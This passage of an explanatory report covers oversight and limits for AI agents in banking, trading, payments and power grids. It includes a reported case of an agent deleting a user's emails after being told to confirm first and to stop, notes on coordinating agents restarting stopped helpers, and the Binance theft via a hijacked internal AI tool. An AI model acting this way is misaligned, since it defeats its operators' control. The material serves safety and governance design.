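Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

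More recent experiments found that wrong AI advice had much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and good advice led them to correct a mistake in another 29. Time pressure did not make them give in to wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Wrong advice swayed 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups more often rejected correct advice. Rejecting correct advice at an approval gate would delay legitimate payments.

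According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not, and the setting probably explains some of the disagreement. The effect was weak or absent when experts did work resembling their real jobs, and stronger when paid online workers judged matters in which they had no stake. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. A system that lets a clerk approve with one click but requires a written reason for refusal therefore pushes the clerk towards approval.

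None of these rates can be assumed to hold for a particular bank's clerks. The bank could copy Anthropic's method and add forged test invoices to the approval queue, with software that blocks the payment whatever the clerk decides. If the clerks caught 30 out of 30, the 3/*n* rule would put their miss rate below 10%, provided the test invoices resembled real forgeries.

Long use of automation may also erode the skills reviewers need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same now applies to agents, although they describe the evidence as still emerging. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate reviewers,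 train them to notice fatigue and keep them practising the work itself. Practice takes staff time, which reduces the savings that justified using the agent.

### What a stop has to do

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, but this works only if the model complies. A dependable way to stop an agent, like a dependable limit on its authority, therefore has to work outside the model. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

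Someone must be able to stop the agent at any hour. In most settings, everyone on duty should be able to do this without a manager's consent, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a late one. Restarting the agent can require more authority than stopping it, because by then there is time to investigate. The agent should have no access to the stop control.

A stop button has to cut off the agent's ability to act. Revoking the agent's credentials does this only if the connected systems check them at every request. If a payment system accepts a revoked key until it expires 15 minutes later, an agent that makes 50 payments a minute of up to $1,000 each could send up to $750,000 after someone presses the button.

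When an agent creates other agents, they may have their own credentials and will keep running if a stop command doesn't reach them. A coordinating agent may also treat a stopped helper as a fault and start a replacement. The operator therefore needs a record of which agent created which, so that one command can revoke the whole group's access, cancel its scheduled jobs and prevent new agents from starting.

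Some actions will already be under way when a person stops an agent. The bank can hold payments that are still in a queue, but it has to ask the receiving bank to return those it has sent. Stopping a job halfway can also do more harm than letting it finish. If the switching agent disconnects a hospital's main supply before connecting the backup, a stop between the two steps leaves the hospital without power. Connecting the backup first avoids this. Designers can look in advance for points where an interruption would do harm and arrange the steps so that it is safe to stop at any of them.

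Many organisations do not seem to know how well their controls would work. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes. In an hour, the payment agent could lose up to $3 million unless a cumulative cap stopped it first.

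Stopping an agent does not reverse its past actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as one way errors persist, because restoring a system to an earlier state does not undo what happened outside it. Faye (2026) reports in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* that 11 of 25 technology and security leaders surveyed admitted they could not fully reconstruct what agents had done across their systems. Without that reconstruction, staff cannot tell which payments to recall or which claimants to contact.

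### When switching off is unsafe

A safe state is one that a system can be put into after a failure so that it does no further harm. Being off is a safe state for an agent that drafts reports, but it may not be for one that keeps a service running.

| Agent | Harm if it simply stops | Safer state | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice agent | Suppliers go unpaid | Hold payments to new accounts and keep all records | Clerks pay urgent invoices |
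| Switching agent | An overloaded line stays overloaded | Accept no more commands from the agent and alert the control room | Operators switch by hand, with automatic protection still active |
| Benefits agent | Claimants wait without income | Continue existing payments and issue no refusals | Caseworkers take the most urgent claims first |

Stopping an agent at one firm can also harm others. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members worried that shutting off a system with a kill switch could impede payments across the financial system. Members also suggested circuit breakers for certain higher-risk uses. These preset controls pause or restrict activity when it crosses a threshold. A restriction can be narrower than a shutdown. For example, the bank could stop the invoice agent from releasing money but let it keep preparing payments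 for clerks.

A manual fallback needs enough staff to be useful. If each of the 600 hourly actions takes five minutes by hand, keeping up would require 50 people working at once. A team of six could handle 72 an hour, leaving a backlog of more than 4,200 after eight hours, so the organisation would have to decide beforehand which cases to handle first. If California's grid operator reassigned its outage analysts, it would have to find 40 hours of their time, or five full shifts, on the day its agents failed.

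The fallback must also keep working despite the fault that stopped the agent, so it should not depend on the same model supplier or database. A rehearsal can expose such dependencies. It also gives staff practice and shows how long the changeover takes. Of the 25 leaders in Faye's survey, only four had tested an incident involving AI or an agent.

### Whether human approval can scale

Many security specialists regard human approval as essential for high-impact actions. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the conference called for human oversight of high-risk actions, together with a separate identity, narrow permissions and an audit trail for each agent. ISACA describes a stricter arrangement in which an agent must obtain a person's cryptographic signature before it transfers money, deploys code or opens sensitive data. Organisations seem to follow similar rules in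 practice, as none of the 19 in Faye's survey with agents in production let them take high-risk actions without a person involved. EU law also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

The main reasons for this position are judgement and accountability. A person may know something that no database records, such as that a supplier has just gone bankrupt or that a claimant is in hospital. A named approver also has to answer for the decision, although that is unfair if they had ten seconds to decide and no independent information.

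Critics reply that people are too slow and too easily worn down. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, quotes Francis deSousa of Google Cloud, who called human involvement in many cyber defence processes "just too slow" against attacks by agents. A breach can take 30 seconds, so this is a good argument against requiring human approval before blocking an intruder. The argument is poor when applied to a large payment, which can be held for a few hours while a person reviews it.

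Anthropic's alternative is an automated check on each action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Replacing people with software also has a weakness, because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

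Other proposals keep people involved but change what they decide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution, flagging irreversible actions, having agents point out their own uncertainty and redirecting them mid-task. Some products already let the reviewer alter a proposed action as well as accept or reject it. Anthropic's usage data give this approach some support. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of plans. The figures show that users paid closer attention to plans, but not necessarily that they were better at detecting danger, since they may have rejected many plans out of preference.

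The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because the evidence of rubber-stamping comes mainly from cases where reviewers get frequent requests with little information. It applies much less to a trained person who makes a few important decisions a day with independent information. If automatic limits handle most of the invoice agent's work and only five payments an hour go to a clerk, the clerk has 12 minutes for each, which is long enough to call the supplier.

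## How do banks, markets and payment systems limit agents?

Nobody can review each order from a trading program that sends hundreds a second, so stock markets relied on automatic limits long before AI agents appeared. The same limits apply to agents that trade. Payment law is less suited to agents, because much of it is still based on a person authorising each payment.

### Controls for automated trading

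The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. A broker's software must check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject those that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, so it can't simply leave them to the customer.

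The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, are more detailed. They require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. They also require a throttle that disables a strategy after it has traded a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem.

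Exchanges apply the last set of limits. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They halt it again if the fall reaches 13%, and end trading for the day if it reaches 20%.

| Control | Who operates it | What it stops | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trade limit | Broker or trading firm | Orders that are too large or badly priced | Harmful orders below the limit |
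| Throttle on repeated trades | Trading firm | A strategy stuck in a loop | Losses spread over several strategies |
| Kill function | Trading firm | Orders still waiting at an exchange | Trades already completed |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Exchanges | All trading after a steep fall | A fault at one firm that barely moves the index |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm explains how it happened.

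Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the program's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once turned Power Peg on, so orders with that setting started the old function on that server. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not retested the function.

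The fault turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit, but no software enforced it. Staff then made the fault worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

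At the fault's average pace, Knight's positions would have passed the $2 million limit in under a second. Software that enforced the limit could therefore have stopped the trading almost immediately, without anyone having to understand the cause. A market-wide circuit breaker did not help because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so the index barely moved. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

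### Applying these rules to agents

EU law treats trading as algorithmic when a computer sets features of an order such as timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. An LLM agent that places orders fits that definition. Pre-trade limits check only the order, so they should work as well on an LLM agent as on older software.

Testing is a bigger problem. The EU standards require a firm to test an algorithm before deployment and after a substantial update, but a firm that rents its model may not learn of an update in time to test it. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium discussed suppliers that change their models at short notice. Some members questioned whether AI adds anything new to the risks of algorithmic trading. Others pointed out that AI systems can respond differently to the same input and operate at a greater scale.

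How to limit agents is, for now, mostly a question about future use. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, reports that Menon, the former head of Singapore's central bank, asked why an agent should have looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager. By that reasoning, an agent's position limits should be at least as strict as a human trader's, and may need to be stricter because an agent can reach them much faster.

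### How agents within their limits can deepen a fall

A firm's limits apply to its own orders. They don't prevent herding, in which many firms buy or sell at once.

Suppose 100 funds use agents that each sell $2 million of shares for every 1% the market falls, up to $25 million a day. Suppose also that the market falls 1% for every $250 million of shares sold. A 1% fall then triggers $200 million of sales, which push prices down by another 0.8%. That fall triggers more sales, and so on. If *x* is the initial fall and *b* is the further fall that each 1% causes, the total is:

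*x* + *bx* + *b*²*x* + … = *x* / (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is 0.8, so an initial fall of 2% grows to 10%. Each agent has sold $20 million and is still within its limit. If only 50 funds used such agents, *b* would be 0.4 and the fall would end at 3.3%. If *b* reached 1, the selling would continue until the agents hit their caps, exchanges halted trading or enough buyers appeared. In real markets, some buyers usually step in when prices drop, which lowers *b*, but few may do so in a panic.

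According to Breeden, agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could make prices more volatile when markets are already under stress. The danger would grow if the agents' objectives drifted from the ones their firms set. Members of the Bank of England's consortium noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause failures at several firms at once, even when the underlying models differ.

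Project Logos is an attempt to study the problem before it appears in real markets. The Bank of England is working on it with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The researchers have LLM agents trade in a simulated market to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding. Breeden described the project in June but gave no results.

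An earlier experiment suggests that herding is not inevitable. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had LLMs play laboratory games in which each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value and sees what others have done. The models relied more on their own clues and less on the crowd than people do. They could still be led to herd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit.

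This is only partly reassuring, because each trader in the game has a separate clue. Agents that read the same news through the same model in effect share one clue, and could all sell at once without copying one another.

Breeden suggests that simulations could also test remedies, such as building public policy goals into agents' objectives or giving exchanges a way to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The existing circuit breaker would already interrupt the example's 10% fall at 7%. A pause gives people time to intervene, but the agents may start selling again when trading resumes if nobody has changed them or their instructions.

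Something similar could happen with ordinary savings. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), suggests that if enough consumers let agents manage their money, it might move continuously between accounts as each agent looked for the best deal. If 100,000 agents each moved £10,000 out of one bank on the same morning, the bank would lose £1 billion in deposits, even though every transfer followed a customer's instructions.

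### Consent and liability when an agent pays

Most consumers still use agents only for recommendations and make the payment themselves. Breeden says technology firms, payment systems and merchants are now working to automate payment too, so that a person could tell an agent to refill the fridge.

Current authentication rules make it difficult for agents to pay on a customer's behalf. EU law requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, and the UK has similar rules. The customer must prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting authentication code must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. A customer who asks an agent to buy groceries each week from the cheapest shop doesn't know the amount or the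 payee in advance.

The customer could approve every purchase, but this would remove much of the convenience and risk approval fatigue. The customer could instead give the agent their login details, but the bank then cannot distinguish the agent from the customer. In November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, head of MAS, Singapore's central bank, advised consumers not to do this because safeguards are still too weak. Chia explained that a bank cannot tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is following its instructions (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*).

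A third option is a mandate, a permission that the customer authenticates once and the bank can check each time. It might allow up to £100 a week on groceries until 31 March, and let the customer cancel at any time. Mills recommends that the FCA set minimum conditions for the scope, limits and cancellation of mandates, and for linking an agent's identity to the person it acts for. A direct debit similarly lets a payee collect varying amounts after the customer agrees once, but it names the payee in advance, whereas a shopping agent chooses one.

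Even a clear mandate doesn't settle who pays for a mistake.

| What goes wrong | Difficulty in deciding who pays |
| --- | --- |
| A thief takes over the agent and spends the money | This resembles ordinary payment fraud, but the weak point may be the agent's developer and not the bank |
| The agent spends £300 under a £100 mandate | The customer authorised the agent but not this payment |
| The agent buys the wrong item for £80 | The payment was within the mandate, so the dispute may be with the shop or the agent's developer |
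| A fake shop deceives the agent | The customer authorised the agent, and nobody deceived the customer directly |

In Britain, a bank must normally refund a payment the customer did not authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might argue that giving an agent a password was grossly negligent. US rules on electronic transfers generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Those rules were written with people in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to software.

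About 26% of UK adults in the survey for Mills trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few knew that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. One in five were open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. The British government plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents.

Technology companies and payment networks may each develop their own way of identifying agents, which Breeden warns could split the market into closed systems. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that will show a bank who an agent is, whom it represents, what it may do, and how reliable it is. Goh reports that MAS will also set up a sandbox, a controlled trial, for agents that use digital forms of money. In one use, a company's agent would monitor the company's cash and upcoming bills and move money between accounts. The company would set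 the agent's mandate, and the bank would set its own conditions for accepting each instruction, so an error in the mandate would not automatically lead to a payment.

Mills prefers to develop Britain's agent standards through Open Finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data securely between firms. This would cover savings, insurance and loans as well as payments. The drawback is that people may be using agents for these products before the standards are ready.

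### What supervisors expect of firms

British regulators do not plan a separate rulebook for AI. The Mills Review concludes that the existing framework is sound, including the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm's business. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that firms could expect an FCA guide to good and poor practice later in the year.

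This leaves firms to work out how a senior manager can show that they took reasonable steps to control an agent. Mills describes the change through five human roles: operating AI as a tool, collaborating with it, consulting it, approving the actions it prepares, and observing it act within agreed limits. Responsibility gets harder to trace as the human role moves closer to observing, particularly when outside suppliers provide the model. Breeden doubts the present rules more than Mills does, saying that human review of every agent action is unlikely to be realistic and that finance may therefore need more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability.

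Mills also recommends an "agentic supervisory model", in which the FCA would use AI agents to check firms' submissions, draft requests for information, and look for patterns across firms that no single firm can see. For example, suppose 50 insurers use the same model, each handles 400 claims a month, and each normally refuses 10% of them. An update to the model then raises the refusal rate to 12%. One insurer would see 48 refusals instead of 40, which could easily be chance, but a regulator with data from all 50 would see 2,400 instead of 2,000, which is very unlikely to be.

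Mills would also limit the FCA's agents, letting them advise supervisors and prepare actions for approval but not act on their own while people only observe. The model would also need firms to supply timely, structured data, which may be hard for smaller ones. At the review's launch, the FCA indicated that it expects to move in this direction, according to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*. Such monitoring would find problems sooner, but only after they had affected some customers.

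The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued more formal expectations on 7 October 2026 in its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and, as Digital Policy Alert notes, explicitly include AI agents. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks, with clear responsibility for each. Institutions must also identify, assess and manage those risks from an AI system's development to its retirement. The consultation draft of November 2025 asked institutions to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

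Institutions also remain accountable for AI that others develop or operate for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. A bank that rents an agent therefore can't pass responsibility for the agent's mistakes to the supplier.

The guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management apply from 7 October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls, staff and resources apply from 7 October 2028. They are broad principles and do not set a failure rate or payment cap for agents. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS has not committed to requiring firms to use SAFR, its design for checking agents' actions at runtime.

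US bank supervisors have been more cautious about setting expectations for agents. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which covers how banks test and monitor the models they use. They left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks must still manage the risks of agents under their general duties, and the market access rule still applies to an agent's share orders. But US banks have less specific guidance on validating agents than on validating conventional credit models.

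### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The hackers prepared for months, and their methods included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool, according to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation.

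The tool was Binance's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have done the other steps without AI. An earlier theft supports his view. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, by altering what staff saw on screen when they approved a transfer. The FBI blamed North Korea for that theft too.

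The Binance case shows that attackers can turn a company's own AI tool against it. A hijacked tool is a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its access. Companies therefore need to limit what their internal assistants can reach, including assistants that were never meant to handle money.

The case does not show that an AI agent decided to steal or made a mistake in its normal work. It also provides little evidence about how well authority limits work. To judge that, an investigator would need to know what the tool had permission to do, which limits Binance enforced on it, and whether the attackers could have reached the money another way. If they could have, tighter permissions for the tool might only have slowed them down.

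The protection from a cumulative cap on withdrawals from the exchange's reserves would depend less on how the attackers got in. If the exchange enforced the cap separately from its AI tools and staff accounts, the cap would apply whether a request came from a hijacked agent, a deceived employee or a stolen password. With a cap of $100 million a day, thieves would have needed 63 days to take $6.3 billion.

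## How do electricity grids limit agents?

Whether electricity companies let software act alone depends largely on how quickly a task must be done. Automatic devices handle anything that must happen within a few seconds, and people make or supervise most slower decisions. AI agents so far work on the slower tasks, mostly reading documents and giving advice. Researchers are also designing AI that would issue commands itself, but the two main designs described below have run only in simulation.

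### What a control room does

Operators in a control room keep a power network's supply equal to its demand and keep its equipment within safe limits. They monitor power flows, tell power plants how much to produce and have lines switched on or off. They also watch the frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, automatic devices cut off some customers to keep the rest of the network running.

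| Task | Typical timescale | What does the work | Role for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection | Milliseconds | Relays detect a fault and open breakers | Engineers choose the settings beforehand |
| Frequency control | Seconds | Controls at each power plant react, then central software adjusts the plants' output | Operators monitor the software and can take over |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Software calculates the cheapest safe output for each plant | Operators can review and change the result |
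| Planning | Days or longer | Analysts study forecasts and planned outages | People can check each decision |

Under the N−1 rule, a grid must also be able to survive the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 megawatts (MW), share a flow of 210 MW. Each carries 70 MW, but if one fails, the other two must carry 105 MW each, which is above their rating. Operators must therefore keep the total at or below 200 MW. If an agent raised the flow from 195 to 210 MW, nothing would overload at the time, so a check of the resulting flows alone would approve the command. A proper check has to repeat the calculation with each element removed in turn.

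After a real failure, the weakened grid might not withstand another, so operators rearrange it. Under North American standards, they have at most 30 minutes to correct breaches of the most important limits, which is enough time for a person to review an agent's advice.

A sudden loss of generation leaves much less time. The heavy spinning parts of conventional generators store energy, which slows any change in frequency. Engineers call this inertia. Wind turbines and solar panels usually connect through electronic inverters and add little of it. If a grid suddenly loses a share *d* of its generation, its frequency starts to fall each second by:

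*f* × *d* / (2*H*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency and *H* is the inertia constant, measured in seconds. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) modelled a grid whose *H* fell from about 5.2 to 3.1 seconds when wind turbines replaced its 14 largest generators. If that grid lost 5% of its generation, the frequency would fall by 0.29 Hz a second with the old generators and 0.48 Hz a second with the wind turbines. At those rates, it would take 2.1 seconds with the old generators and 1.2 seconds with the turbines to drop from 60 Hz to 59.4 Hz, the level at which automatic devices start cutting off customers in the model. The power plants' own controls would slow the fall, so a real grid would take somewhat longer to reach that level.

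Shamseldein argues that grids need more automation because response times are becoming too short for human operators. But even 2.1 seconds was too short for anyone to review a command, so at this timescale lower inertia requires faster automatic controls without taking any decisions away from people.

### Official advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies issued the most specific official guidance on AI near physical equipment. It uses the long-established Purdue Model, which divides an industrial network into layers by their distance from the equipment.

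| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and devices that move or switch things | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect odd readings or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Models look for early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
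| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and agents improve workflows and analyse exported data |

In its firmest statement, the guidance says LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". CISA's reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give operators false information.

What counts as a safety decision is not always obvious. Reconnecting a line that a crew is repairing is clearly one. But an agent might leave the crew out of its summary of the day's outages, and an operator who trusts the summary might then reconnect the line. The agent's mistake would have caused the danger, even though the operator made the decision. A utility that wants to follow the advice therefore has to examine how operators use an agent's output, as well as which commands the agent can send.

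CISA also prefers that utilities push data out of the OT network rather than give an AI system standing access to it. An agent in the business network could then read a copy of the line loads but couldn't send a command to a breaker, even if an attacker took control of the agent. But the copy may be out of date, and a person has to relay any recommendation to the control room.

Where AI does control equipment, CISA advises keeping a person in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also advises utilities to set thresholds at which a system returns to conventional automation or manual control. For example, a utility might switch off a load-balancing model if its forecasts were off by more than 5% for ten minutes. So that staff can still take over, CISA suggests training them to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration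 sensors or what they see and hear.

All of this is voluntary. CISA also advises utilities to consider whether an established technology would work before choosing AI. It notes that current AI standards are mostly designed for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure.

### NERC's position

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. In November 2024 it published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but the paper is not binding on utilities. NERC's mandatory security standards, known as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), mostly predate generative AI. They neither endorse nor prohibit it, according to an article on the industry site Energy Central.

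Existing rules still limit how utilities can use agents. If an agent could operate breakers on the high-voltage grid, the system it ran on would normally come under NERC's CIP rules on access, software changes and suppliers. Other NERC standards require certified operators to run the grid in real time, so a utility couldn't simply replace them with an agent.

NERC's work since the white paper has dealt mainly with related problems. In January 2026 it released a roadmap for the CIP standards. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* reports that NERC found the grid increasingly depends on systems it classes as low-impact, including smaller wind and solar plants. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, said that the stricter CIP standards don't cover such systems and that this is a security risk. The risk would grow if one agent or supplier gained access to many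 of these systems at once.

NERC is also considering a parallel "100-series" of CIP standards, described in Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). These would be more flexible and better suited to cloud services and systems run by other companies. That matters for agents because many LLMs run on their suppliers' computers.

A binding standard for AI in grid control rooms is probably years away. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (August 2026) lists AI tools as one of the main subjects for the next three years, along with cloud technology and computational loads, such as data centres. But none of the nine projects that NERC plans to finish before it changes how it writes standards in 2027 is about AI in grid operations. Completed projects have needed two votes on average to pass, and current ones are on track to need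 three or more.

*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent a proposal to federal regulators in November. The proposal covers computing facilities as customers that can disturb the grid, but not AI as a tool for running it.

In Europe, the closest binding rule is in the EU's general AI law, the AI Act, which classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Once that part of the law applies, such systems will have to meet requirements for human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. An assistant that only summarises outage requests would probably fall outside this category. System operators also have technical advice from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, whose working group on AI in network operation finished a report for them in 2024.

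### A learned controller with two checks

Shamseldein's design is for secondary frequency control, which follows the initial reaction of each plant's own controls to a disturbance. In this step, central software adjusts the plants' output to bring the frequency, and the power flows between regions, back to their targets. Shamseldein replaced that software with a Decision Transformer, a neural network built like an LLM that predicts the next adjustment to 48 generators instead of the next word. It learned from 12 simulated hours of a conventional controller's decisions, so it didn't need trial and error on a live grid.

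The network proposes an adjustment every tenth of a second, and each proposal must pass two checks. The first is a piece of algebra that estimates how the change would affect every line:

new flow ≈ measured flow + *h* × change in output

Here *h* is the share of a plant's extra power that travels over a given line. Suppose a line carries 950 MW, can carry 1,000 MW in an emergency, and takes 30% of any extra power from a certain plant. If the network proposed raising that plant's output by 200 MW, the line would carry 1,010 MW, so the check would reject the proposal. This step also covers voltages and how fast each generator may change its output, and takes about two milliseconds.

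Proposals that pass the first check go to a simulation of the next second. The simulation treats all the generators as one large machine and rejects any change that would take the frequency below 59.4 Hz or move it by more than 0.5 Hz a second. If either check rejects a proposal, the conventional controller acts instead. The whole cycle takes about ten milliseconds.

Shamseldein tested the design on a standard model of the north-eastern North American grid, with 140 connection points and 233 lines. In 22 runs of 40 seconds each, the checks rejected 0.78% of proposals. The learned controller reduced the accumulated control error by more than 99%, but this overstates the benefit because the conventional controller's error was already close to zero and the simulation forced supply and demand to balance at every step. Shamseldein acknowledges that the percentage could mislead on its own. The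 lowest frequency was 59.407 Hz with either controller.

The rejection rate also depended heavily on how closely the grid matched the training grid. The table shows results from a separate set of runs at four levels of inertia.

| Inertia constant *H* | Proposals replaced by the conventional controller |
| --- | --- |
| 5.2 seconds (original grid) | 99.9% |
| 4.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| 3.1 seconds (grid used for training) | 1.6% |
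| 2.1 seconds | 11.5% |

On the original grid, the learned controller was safe only because it did almost nothing. In another experiment, the fallback replaced 95% to 100% of a retrained version's proposals. This is good evidence that the fallback works in simulation, but it raises doubts about whether the learned controller is useful. A real grid's inertia changes through the day as power plants start and stop, so a utility couldn't count on the one inertia level at which the controller did best.

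The fallback also protects only against errors that the checks can detect. Generators in different regions can swing against each other, like weights joined by a spring, and if the swings grow they can split a grid. In one analysis, conventional control roughly doubled the damping of these swings while the learned controller added none, although Shamseldein notes that the method can't fully represent how the learned controller behaves. A simulation that treats all the generators as one machine can't show them swinging against each other, so a command that made the swings worse could pass both checks without triggering the fallback.

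Shamseldein also tried to test the N−1 rule by removing 20 generators and 20 lines, one at a time. The grid withstood the loss of each generator. For the lines, the software found a solution in only one of the 20 cases. Shamseldein attributes the failures to the grid model and the solver, not the controller, but the test provides almost no evidence about losing a line.

The check on line flows was more accurate. For a change of 300 MW, it differed from a full calculation by at most 3.33 MW, and Shamseldein recommends a safety margin of about 10 MW. That margin covers the error from simplifying the calculation but not incorrect line ratings, which did the most damage in Rafy's test of TwinGridShield. All the data were synthetic, and Shamseldein has not yet tested the controller with late or corrupted measurements.

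Other researchers correct unsafe commands. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes software that simulates one step ahead, then either runs the proposed action or corrects it. The filter in *Power System CBFs* (Alalem, 2026) changes an unsafe command as little as possible. Correcting a command keeps the controller in charge, but the grid receives a command that the controller never proposed.

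*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) tests a controller on a small system with three generators. The controller certifies, with a chosen probability, that the next frequency reading will stay within limits. Even a very high probability per reading can be a weak guarantee over a long period. With ten readings a second and one miss per million readings, the frequency would leave its limits about once every 28 hours. Not every miss would be dangerous, but the least strict safety integrity level for continuous operation allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

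### Grid-Agent

Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, used LLMs for slower problems. Their system repairs a network that has overloaded lines, voltages outside the permitted range or areas cut off from supply. It divides the work among five agents:

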